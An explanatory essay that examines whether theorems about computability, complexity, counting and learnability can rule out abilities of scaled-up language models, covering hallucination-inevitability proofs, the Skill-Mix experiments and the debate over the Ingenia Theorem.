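# Can limits of computation show which abilities larger language models will gain?

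## What it means to bound an ability in advance

Since the 1930s mathematicians have proved that no computer can solve certain problems, and since the 1960s that others take more steps than any computer could complete. Some writers now use results of this kind to argue that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will never gain certain abilities, however large they grow. Such an argument rests on a bound, which is a proof that no system of a specified kind, with specified resources, can do a specified class of tasks.

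Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a claim of this sort about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software with little or no supervision. They argue that when a task is beyond a certain complexity, an agent can neither do it correctly nor check whether another agent has done so, because the task needs more steps than the model performs. Landymore reported this for the news site Futurism under the headline *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which extends the claim from complex tasks to functional work in general. The headline follows from the theorem only if the work people want from agents is that complex and the model in the proof is the same as the agent in use.

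### What a language model computes, and what scaling changes

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word ("walk" and "ed" in "walked"). To choose each token, the model runs a fixed sequence of calculations, called the forward pass, on the text so far. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the pass again. The amount of arithmetic in a pass depends on the length of the text and the size of the model, not on the difficulty of the question. Sikka and Sikka counted the operations that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, performs on a 17-token prompt. The total was 109,243,372,873 whether the prompt asked the model to explain renewable energy or to solve a small algebra problem.

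If we ignore random sampling of tokens, a model's behaviour is a mathematical function that gives an output for every possible input. An ability is defined more loosely. A model has an ability if it does a named task well enough on the inputs that arise in practice. The difference matters because most of the theorems are about functions, and a machine computes a function only if it gets every output right.

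Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, the network starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network is good at predicting the next word of a text. Scaling means training models of the same general kind with more parameters, data and computation, the three factors named in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

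Language models get smoothly better at predicting text as they grow, but their performance on single tasks improves less evenly. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. CSET points out that this wording omits two conditions they plainly intend: the ability arrives suddenly, and the smaller models give no sign of it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would reserve the word for cases where the network has also formed new, simplified internal representations that accompany the success. Wei and colleagues' definition is enough for asking whether a theorem can rule an ability out. A proof that holds at every scale would be useful if small models are a poor guide to large ones.

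### Four questions about one sum

Will a language model ever add two long whole numbers correctly? There are four separate questions in this, and people often run them together.

One question is whether the task is computable at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) defines a problem as computable if a computing device can solve it in principle. Addition is computable because the school method of summing each column from the right and carrying the one works for numbers of any length. The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. No program answers this correctly in every case, and a bigger computer doesn't help. Mole's *Computational Complexity* (2025) recounts how Alan Turing showed that giving his simple imaginary machine more memory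 or more sophisticated steps doesn't change which functions it can compute. Similar arguments exist for language models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) cites Banerjee and colleagues, who used the halting problem to construct a case where a model must hallucinate, that is, give a false or nonsensical answer. The usual reply, reflected in that paper's title, is that errors which must occur somewhere may still be too rare to matter.

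Computable problems also differ in how long they take to solve. Some would take longer than anyone can wait, but adding two *n*-digit numbers in columns takes about *n* small steps, so doubling their length only doubles the work.

The next question is which tasks a model's design can express, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters would carry them out. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, chooses each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. As Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, such a model cannot add two arbitrary integers. If the numbers are long enough, digits that the answer depends on fall outside those preceding words. The transformer, the design behind most current large language models, can use all the text in its input. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, maintains a public contest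 to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 unseen pairs. The rules require ordinary token-by-token output, so that the surrounding code cannot do the carrying for the model. Some entrants set the parameters by hand, and by April 2026 the smallest of these models had 10 parameters and got every test sum right. This proves by construction that a transformer can express ten-digit addition, but it doesn't settle whether one can express thousand-digit addition.

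Last, a task is learnable if training on a feasible amount of data and computation would find such a setting. In the contest's separate category for models whose parameters come from a general-purpose training method, the smallest model with a perfect score had 62 parameters. Papailiopoulos attributes the gap between hand-set and trained models to the fact that training may not be able to find parameters that can be set by hand. Training on ordinary text is a much less direct way to learn sums. In the figures that Wei and colleagues collect, the GPT-3 models began to get three-digit sums right at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 also learned a great deal besides sums, but it gives some idea of how much larger a model can need to be for training to find a working setting than for one to exist.

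### Worst cases, P and NP

Saying that a problem takes too long requires a measure of time that does not depend on one machine or one input. The usual measure is worst-case complexity, which is how the time needed for the hardest inputs of each size grows as inputs get longer. It uses the hardest inputs because easy ones prove little. As Mole observes, any problem becomes easy on a few chosen inputs if somebody works out the answers beforehand and stores them in a table. Measuring average difficulty instead requires knowing how often each input turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report a common observation that the worst case is often the more reliable measure unless one makes fairly specific assumptions.

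P is the class of problems that some method solves, on every input, in at most about *N^k* steps, where *N* is the length of the input and *k* is a fixed whole number. Addition is in P. A method whose steps grow exponentially takes about 2^*N* steps instead. At *N* = 10, *N*³ and 2^*N* are almost equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. At *N* = 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes *N*³ steps in a thousandth of a second and 2^*N* steps in about 40 trillion years.

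NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, in the same *N^k* sense, whether or not it can find them quickly. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) Mole's example is a large jigsaw with a misleading picture. Assembling it may take a hopelessly long search, but anyone can see whether the finished puzzle is right.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One example is deciding whether some route through a subway network visits every station exactly once. Nobody has a method that does this quickly for every network. Anyone who found one could convert it into a fast method for deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and into fast methods for many other problems. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists,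 and so that P and NP are different classes. This is unproved, and arguments from NP-hardness depend on it. They also depend on the assumption that no physical device is exponentially faster than a Turing machine, which is very probably true of ordinary hardware. Quantum computers are the most likely exception.

None of this settles how hard a task is in the form people encounter. Certain questions about the game of Tetris, such as how many lines a given sequence of blocks can complete, are NP-hard even to answer approximately. The proof translates logic problems into sequences of blocks, but Mole stresses that real players get random sequences, which the theorem doesn't cover. He says that for a hardness result to bear directly on human intelligence, the problem would have to be hard in a significant share of the cases people actually encounter, hard even when a roughly right answer is enough,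 and hard for methods that rely partly on chance. Researchers have not yet established results that strong for naturally arising problems.

### Which limit the sceptics have in mind

People who doubt that language models can reach human level often don't make clear which limit they mean. Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, sorted a number of well-known arguments into five kinds.

| Kind of argument | Claim about human-level use of language | An example from Guerzhoy |
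|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
| Intractable | Computers could produce it in principle, but not in feasible time | Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
| Unlearnable | A fast enough program exists, but feasible amounts of data will not lead training to it | LeCun's argument that a system needs an internal model of the world |
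| Not representable | No setting of the model's parameters produces it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison of language models with n-gram models |
| Category error | Producing it is not a matter of computation | Chomsky's argument that true intelligence includes moral thinking |

The first four rows match the four questions about addition. The category-error argument is different, since no theorem about computation could establish it. Guerzhoy also separates definite claims that a task is uncomputable or intractable from conjectures that it may be, because the definite claims need a proof.

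Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of these arguments come down to learnability, including some that seem at first to concern uncomputability or what a model can represent. This is partly a result of his method. When a critic says that models lack some mechanism, he by default treats this as a claim about learning, because sufficiently large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Someone more interested in what a transformer of fixed size can do in one forward pass would move several arguments back to the "not representable" row. Still, his reading sensibly puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. If suitable parameters probably exist, the sceptic has to show that training will not find them. Guerzhoy judges even the arguments he can state precisely to be far from proof, because they either rely on cognitive science that is too undeveloped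 or draw on worst-case results that do not cover the average case.

### From a theorem to a missing ability

Written out in full, the inference from a limit of computation to an ability that models will never have needs four premises:

1. There is a theorem that no system of kind *S*, with resources *R*, can do the tasks in class *T*.
2. The ability in question lies in *T*.
3. The system that people will really use is of kind *S* and stays within *R*.
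4. The ability matters, in that people pay for it or ordinary thinking depends on it.

The words "can do" in the first premise make a problem with the second easy to miss. A typical theorem shows that for every system *s* in *S*, there is some task *t* in *T* and some input *x* on which *s* gives the wrong answer. People want to conclude that for one named task, every *s* in *S* fails on a good share of the inputs that arise in practice. The theorem does not imply this, because different systems may fail on different tasks, and the input on which a system fails may never arise in practice.

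The third premise depends on how people run the model. In a University of Illinois programming exercise, students train a tiny model to add 82 and 78 either by giving 160 immediately or by first writing out the column sums and carries. A theorem about what a model can do without intermediate text covers the first method but not necessarily the second. Vishal Sikka, in remarks that Landymore quotes, accepts that components built around a "pure" language model can overcome the limit in his paper. Scaling also increases the resources, so a theorem for one fixed *R* does not apply to a larger model unless the proof also covers the larger *R*.

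Arguments of this form can succeed. All the premises hold for n-gram models and the task of adding long numbers, and no amount of extra training text would have enabled those models to do that task. The conclusion does not apply to transformers, which are not of kind *S*.

Disagreement about present and future language models is mostly about which premises hold. Van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, so no feasible amount of scaling will produce it. A second view is that problems proven to be hard rarely prevent a model from gaining a useful ability, because a useful ability seldom requires an exact answer to every possible input. A third view is that the bounds are true and informative for a specific design with fixed resources, but no longer apply once engineers change the design or add resources.

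## What counting possible behaviours shows

The simplest bound on language models comes from counting, and it needs no theory of how they work. There are far fewer possible models than possible behaviours, so most behaviours cannot be produced by any model.

If a task has a yes/no answer and its input is a string of *n* bits (zeros and ones), there are 2^*n* possible inputs. A behaviour assigns one of the two answers to each input, so there are 2^(2^*n*) possible behaviours. With two bits there are four inputs and 16 behaviours, including "both bits are 1" and "the bits differ". With five bits there are more than four billion behaviours.

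If a model has *P* parameters and the computer stores each one in *b* bits, there are 2^(*bP*) ways to set them. Each setting gives one behaviour, and some settings give the same one, so the model can realise at most 2^(*bP*) behaviours. Whenever *bP* is smaller than 2^*n*, there are some behaviours that no setting gives.

A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits. An input of 44 bits, or about three tokens, can take 2^44 values, about 1.76 × 10^13. Specifying a yes/no behaviour takes one bit for each of these values, so the model can reach at most about one in 2^(1.6 × 10^12) (a number with roughly 480 billion digits) of the yes/no behaviours on three tokens. Scaling barely changes this limit, because doubling the number of parameters allows for only one more bit of input. A model a thousand times larger gains ten bits, which is less than one token.

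The shortfall remains at 45 bits even if the model only has to be right most of the time. Suppose we count a behaviour as reached when some setting of the parameters agrees with it on 90% of inputs. Each setting then covers up to about 2^(0.47 × 2^*n*) behaviours instead of one. At 44 bits the count no longer excludes anything, but at 45 bits the model still misses all but about one in 2^(2.7 × 10^12) behaviours. Any flaw in using this count against language models is therefore not that it requires perfect accuracy.

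### What the count leaves out

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use a version of the counting argument as one of several arguments that hallucination is inevitable. They measure a function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. There are only about 2^*c* programs of length up to *c*, so on long enough inputs, nearly all functions need a longer program than the one that describes the model. The model must therefore get some input wrong for each of these functions. They also claim that a complex enough function can push the expected error as high as one likes. This is false for yes/no questions, because any fixed model agrees with a randomly chosen function on about half of the inputs.

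The core of the lemma is correct, but it is hard to say which ability it rules out. A typical behaviour on 44-bit inputs is like a table of 17.6 trillion coin tosses. No rule much shorter than the table can reproduce it. Nobody could explain the task to a model or another person, or mark the answers without having the table. The count gives each of these tables the same weight as addition, and they make up almost the whole total, so its conclusion is effectively about them.

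The same count also holds for every program that fits on a two-terabyte disk, since two terabytes is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. It holds for brains too, if a brain can store only a finite amount. A brain that held a thousand times as much as the trillion-parameter model would fall short at 54 bits of input instead of 44. People can talk, do sums and write software while lacking almost every possible behaviour, so a model could lack almost every behaviour and still have all of these abilities.

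At eight bits a character, there are at most 2^8,000 descriptions of a thousand characters, so at most that many tasks can be described at that length. The count allows the model up to 2^(1.6 × 10^13) behaviours, which is far more. The count therefore cannot rule out any of these tasks, though it doesn't show that the model can do them either. It can rule out a task only if the task is a long list of unrelated answers, such as the birthdates of millions of people, an example from Mohsin and colleagues.

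### Short descriptions can hide long computations

A task that is easy to state may still be out of reach. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists several tasks that take a line to describe and an enormous time to carry out. One is to write down every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. At *n* = 30 there are more than a billion strings. Another is to decide which statements are provable in Presburger arithmetic, a formal language for whole numbers that has addition and order but no multiplication. For the hardest statements of length *n*, this takes at least about 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps, where *c* is some positive constant. Neither result depends on the unproved belief that P and NP differ. Both come from studying the particular task, and counting possible behaviours would not have revealed them.

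Studying particular tasks is much harder than counting. The clearest evidence comes from circuits, which are networks of gates that each take in two bits and put out one. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that almost all functions of *n* bits need circuits of about 2^*n*/*n* gates. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) derives the same result from the length of descriptions. Describing a circuit of *s* gates requires listing each gate's inputs, which takes about *s* log *s* bits in all. A typical function is a table of 2^*n* bits with no shorter description, so *s* log *s* has to reach 2^*n*, which happens when *s* is about 2^*n*/*n*. For 44-bit inputs, that is around 400 billion gates.

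Shannon's proof doesn't identify one of these functions. In *3.1n− o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, Li and Yang (2021) proved that an explicit function, meaning one in P or NP, needs at least 3.1*n* gates, less an amount that becomes negligible relative to *n* as *n* grows. At 44 bits, 3.1*n* is about 136. Researchers had reached 2*n* in 1965 and 3*n* in 1984. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) mentions a recent preprint by Mishra and Santhanam that reports 3.5*n*, and newer work cites a bound of about 4*n*. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), nobody has yet proved that a specific function in NP needs 10*n* gates.

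The method behind these bounds, gate elimination, is easiest to see with parity, which is whether an *n*-bit string contains an odd number of 1s. If we fix the value of one input bit, some gate that the bit feeds becomes unnecessary, and we can delete it. Parity still depends on the remaining bits, so we can repeat this until one bit is left, which shows that the circuit had at least *n* − 1 gates. Better bounds come from functions that remain nontrivial under cleverer restrictions, and from showing that each restriction removes three or more gates. Li and Yang think it hopeless to get beyond a fixed multiple of *n* this way, because the method uses only small neighbourhoods of the circuit.

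The word "explicit" is important here because a very hard function is easy to define in one sentence. One example is the alphabetically first function of *n* bits among those that need the most gates, but finding it from that definition takes a gigantic search. *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Chen, Hirahara and Ren, 2023) defines a problem that takes far less computation to solve and still needs 2^*n*/*n* gates. The problem lies in a class that allows exponential time and one bit of outside help. So a function can have a short description and still be almost as hard for circuits as a random table. Nobody has a comparable proof for a function that a computer can calculate, or at least check, quickly. Such proofs exist for weaker kinds of circuit. For instance, a circuit of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to compute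 parity.

### Truths made to contradict the model

Diagonal arguments also prove that every model fails somewhere, but they construct the failure instead of counting. Georg Cantor used the method in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues apply it to language models by numbering all the models in some collection, including every stage of each one's training, and numbering all possible inputs. They then define a function *f*, the "ground truth", whose correct answer for each input number *i* is something other than what model number *i* outputs. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one input wrong.

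The collection can contain every model of any size that runs in polynomial time, so this theorem, like the count, holds at every scale. A stronger version defines *f* on input number *i* to differ from the answers of all models up to number *i*, so each model fails on infinitely many inputs. Mohsin and colleagues restate both results, but their proof of the stronger one contains a slip. Their formula *k* mod (*k* + 1) is meant to return to each model repeatedly, but it always equals *k*, so it reaches each model only once. The construction by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this problem.

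In these proofs, to hallucinate means to disagree with *f*. Suppose input number 7 is "What is the capital of France?" and model number 7 answers "Paris". The proof then defines the correct answer as something other than "Paris". In the stronger version, *f* contradicts each model on every later input as well, even where the model is right. Xu and colleagues apply this to real hallucinations by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. They would need to show that some such *f* is a task people set, and the proof gives no reason to think so.

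They come closer with a theorem about orderings, which they present as an abstraction of ranking films or arranging events by date. For any model, there is a computable ordering on which it keeps making mistakes, however many correct comparisons it has seen. But the ordering again depends on the model, and another system could get it right. The same is true of the *f* that contradicts a single model, because a program can compute *f* by running that model and changing its answer.

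Xu and colleagues also state conditions on their theorems. The bound for a single model does not apply once a system gets information about *f* from a source other than training examples, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* raises the objection that the failures may be too rare to matter. Proving that there are infinitely many failures, rather than one, does not answer this objection, because infinitely many failures can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only ten among the first billion whole numbers.

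The halting problem is a better candidate for a missing ability because it is a named task. Turing's proof that no program can solve it also uses a diagonal argument. If some program *H* could always predict whether a given program stops on a given input, we could use it to write another program, *D*. *D* takes the text of a program and uses *H* to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input. *D* then does the opposite, looping forever if *H* predicts that the program stops and stopping if *H* predicts that it runs forever. When *D* is run on its own text, *H*'s prediction is wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist.

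Mohsin and colleagues show that any language model must get infinitely many cases of the halting problem wrong. If it failed on only finitely many, we could attach a list of the right answers for those, and the patched model would solve the whole problem, which no program can do. They also argue that such questions are not contrived, since users ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. But users ask about one loop at a time, and the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. A model can learn to recognise that a loop that counts to ten stops, and can learn many less obvious cases too. The theorem gives no estimate of how many loops in real software a particular model would get wrong. Another of their examples, asking a model for a sentence that it cannot generate, is the diagonal construction written as a prompt.

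Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is the counterpart for mathematical proof. It applies to any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to build, for any such set, a sentence that is true exactly if the axioms do not prove it. They don't, so the sentence is true. We can add it as an axiom, but there will be another true sentence that the larger set does not prove.

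Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding cannot be computation, because mathematicians can see that the sentences Gödel showed to be unprovable within a system are true. The usual objection is that we can see this only if we know the system's axioms are consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complex enough to match a mathematician's reasoning. If Penrose were right, his conclusion would apply to every computer program, regardless of whether it is a language model or how large it is. Gödel's theorem itself shows only that a system cannot prove certain sentences, such as the one built from its own axioms, which a different system can easily prove.

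### The count that runs the other way

On the opposite side of the debate, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) also uses counting, against the "stochastic parrots" view that all of a model's behaviours were already in its training text. Arora and Goyal argue that ordinary language requires combinations of skills, and that there are far more combinations than any training text could contain. A model that can handle most of these combinations must have learned to combine skills.

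Arora and Goyal give the example of a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume that understanding any piece of text requires a small, random set of skills like these. They also assume that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions track its excess loss, which is the part of its prediction error that does not come from the unpredictability of language. Scaling experiments suggest that increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves this excess.

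Because the skills are mixed at random, any sizeable set of texts involves most skills in about the usual proportion. Mistakes therefore cannot be concentrated on a large share of the skills, and when they become rarer overall, they become rarer for most individual skills. To extend this argument to combinations of skills, Arora and Goyal join texts together. A pair of texts is about twice as likely to contain a mistake as a single text, but a tenfold increase in scale cancels this out by halving the excess loss. The larger model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller model had for single skills. A thousandfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of eight.

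In their worked example there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10^10 tokens is good at most of them individually. A larger model trained on 10^13 tokens should then be proficient in most groups of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such groups, so even if every token in the training text introduced a new group, the text would contain fewer than one in a hundred trillion of them.

This count is much more useful than the pessimistic one because it concerns things people do with language. But Arora and Goyal assume that models generalise. They start from the experimental finding that prediction error on unseen text falls, and work out what this means for skills, without explaining why training produces the fall. Their groups of eight skills are also loose, because the skills may be spread over eight separate texts joined end to end. Their guarantee covers only text like the training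 text, and it allows some skills and combinations to remain unlearned.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested whether models can combine skills within one short passage. They collected 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picked *k* skills and a topic at random, and the model had to write about the topic using all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for each prompt with four skills. GPT-4 did most of the grading, with human spot checks. In a stricter version, a model got no credit for a skill it mentioned by name, and the researchers left out the 17 skills that occur most often in ordinary web text.

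| Share of prompts with full marks (best of three attempts) | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, standard version | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harsher version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard version | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, harsher version | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, standard version | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

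The number of combinations is not enough to prove that GPT-4's successes were new, because the harsher version has about three billion prompts with five skills, while Yu and colleagues estimate that a large public training corpus contains up to 50 billion sentences. So they also estimate how rare each combination should be, using estimates that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences with five given skills and a given topic is at most 0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × (5 × 10^10), or about 0.07. On these estimates, at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations were in the corpus, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so some of its successes must have been new. With six skills the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of the successes must have been new.

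The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that skills occur independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Rhetorical devices probably cluster, since a debating manual or a satirical column may contain many of them within a few lines. If groups of five were just twice as common as the calculation assumes, the corpus could have contained every five-skill combination that GPT-4 got right. The six-skill result is much better evidence, because it would hold even if groups of six were up to about eighty times as common as assumed. However, it depends on GPT-4 marking its own work, and the researchers noticed that models tend to favour their own family. Human markers would not obviously have solved this, because they disagreed with one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

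Taken at face value, the result shows that a 2023 model could sometimes combine familiar skills in ways it had not seen, though it failed on more than nine in ten of the hardest prompts. The test gives no evidence about whether a model can learn a skill that is absent from its training text.

Even this modest success is evidence against giving all behaviours equal weight, as the pessimistic count does. Suppose that training were equally likely to produce any behaviour that fits the training data. For a yes/no question that is not in the data, exactly half of those behaviours answer yes, so the trained model would do no better than chance, however much data it had trained on. A random piece of text has practically no chance of working six rhetorical devices into five sensible sentences about sewing. Training must therefore favour some behaviours over others that fit the same data equally well,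 a tendency that researchers call inductive bias. We cannot learn from either count which behaviours training favours, or how much data it takes to find them.

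## The view that human-level ability cannot be learned from data

Counting shows that training must favour some behaviours over others, but it doesn't show whether training can find human behaviour in particular. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that it cannot. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist, and a computer may even be able to run it quickly. But they deny that anyone can find such a program from examples of human behaviour in a feasible amount of time. They are arguing against the prediction that machine learning will inevitably and soon produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can deal with new problems in any area, as people do.

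### Dr Ingenia's task

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in far better conditions than any real one. Real developers train language models mostly on text from the internet, which contains errors and lacks much of its original context. Dr Ingenia can draw perfect examples at will, each consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. Dr Ingenia can also use any learning method, including those nobody has invented.

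Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. They write each situation *s* as a string of *n* bits and each behaviour as a string of *m* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of behaviours that humans might show in situation *s*, and *D* is the distribution that the examples come from. Dr Ingenia gets a way of sampling from *D* and a limit *K* on program length, and must find a program *A* within that limit such that

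Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction |*B_s*|/|*B*| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human, which is assumed to be the same in every situation. The last term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which *A* must beat chance. It only has to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/*n^d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large.

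This is a very low pass mark. If 5 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human in each situation, a program choosing at random would act like a human 0.5% of the time. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the required margin above chance is one in 10,000, so a program that acted like a human 0.51% of the time would pass. The learning method also only has to produce such a program with non-negligible probability δ(*n*), so it may fail on most attempts.

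The proof still works if every program under consideration runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes entirely from searching for the program, not from running it once Dr Ingenia has it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real task is at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's imaginary one. If the task is infeasible with perfect data and a pass mark barely above chance, it must also be infeasible with poor data and a higher pass mark. This reasoning is sound as long as every change from the real task to the imaginary one makes the task easier.

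### The proof

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to people. The solver can draw examples from some distribution, each of them a string of *n* bits labelled 0 or 1. The solver also receives a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some fast program of length at most *k* gives the right label every time.
2. No program of length at most *k*, fast or slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

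The solver has to say which case holds. The margin in the second case shrinks extremely fast as *n* grows. With *c* = 1/2 and *n* = 10,000, it is 1/2^100, or less than one in 10^30, whereas a non-negligible margin such as 1/*n*² is still one in 100 million. In effect, the solver must decide whether a perfect program exists or no program does better than a coin toss. This can be hard because labels that follow a hidden rule can look just like coin tosses to anyone who hasn't found the rule.

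*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that this problem is hard. The question had been open since about 1990, when Ko asked whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard and showed that relativizing proofs could not settle it. A relativizing proof is one that would still hold if every program could consult the same outside source of answers, and many standard arguments in the field are of this type. Hirahara's proof does not relativize. It uses random choices to translate NP problems into learning problems, so a fast method for the learning problem would give a fast method, possibly a randomized one, for every problem in NP.

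Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a solution to Dr Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose that some fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning. Given a case of Perfect-vs-Chance, we can do the following:

1. Treat the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, so that chance is 1/2, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run *M* many times, which gives many candidate programs.
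3. Test every candidate on fresh examples.
4. If the best candidate clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Repeated runs of *M* will eventually find a program that does better than chance if a perfect program exists, and will find none otherwise. Few repetitions are needed. When δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) are both 1/100, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%, and 400,000 fresh examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. The whole procedure is therefore fast if *M* is fast. Assuming, as nearly everyone does, that NP problems have no fast randomised solution, a fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance would contradict Hirahara's result, so no fast *M* can exist.

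Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that any system built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that it will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much it improves. They apply this to single capacities such as language or reasoning as well, because each covers an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building the capacities separately and joining them up wouldn't help, because if both steps were fast, the whole process would be fast too, which the theorem rules out. They attribute the apparent success of chatbots to lenient testing. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* that builds on the theorem, goes further and says that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

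### Where the proof loses sight of people

In his reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* for the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the task, but for whatever distribution comes with the case of Perfect-vs-Chance in the proof. In Step 1 of the procedure, *M* receives examples that no human produced. If *M* can learn human behaviour but fails on those examples, the procedure gives wrong answers, and there is no contradiction with Hirahara.

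The proof does rule out a fast method that learns from every distribution a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy notes that the appendix to the original paper assumes such a method, one that works "regardless of the distribution". But researchers have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are quick to compute but infeasible to learn. Whether human behaviour is one of these functions is still an open question, and the proof includes nothing about human behaviour.

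Guerzhoy observes that every line of the proof stays the same if we replace human behaviour with the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The proof would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also apply to learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial. Labelling photographs is a narrow task and human thought is open-ended, as van Rooij and colleagues could answer, but no step in the proof uses that open-endedness.

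Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because the general problem of solving logic puzzles is NP-complete (NP-hard and also in NP). The general problem, known as SAT, is to decide whether each variable in a set can be made true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. There is a fast method for solving it when no condition mentions more than two variables.

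This also undermines the lower bound. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to cope with every distribution instead of one makes it harder. Nobody has shown that it is easier overall.

A smaller gap concerns program size. The proof requires the learned program to be no longer than *k*, the length within which a perfect program is promised to exist. But developers often train models that are much larger than they need to be, as in the addition contest, where trained models needed more parameters than hand-set ones. Hirahara describes his setting as lying between proper learning, where the answer must have the same form as the hidden rule, and improper learning, where any efficient program will do. This gap is easier to close than the other one. If secure encryption of the usual kind is possible, some quickly computable functions look random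 to every fast learner, no matter how large a program it produces. However, this argument needs a stronger unproved assumption, and those functions aren't human behaviour either.

### Could a better proof work?

Guerzhoy does not claim that human-level ability is learnable, and he thinks someone could conceivably prove a theorem of this type about real human behaviour. One way would be to show that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. This looks unpromising because human behaviour has so much structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. The proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

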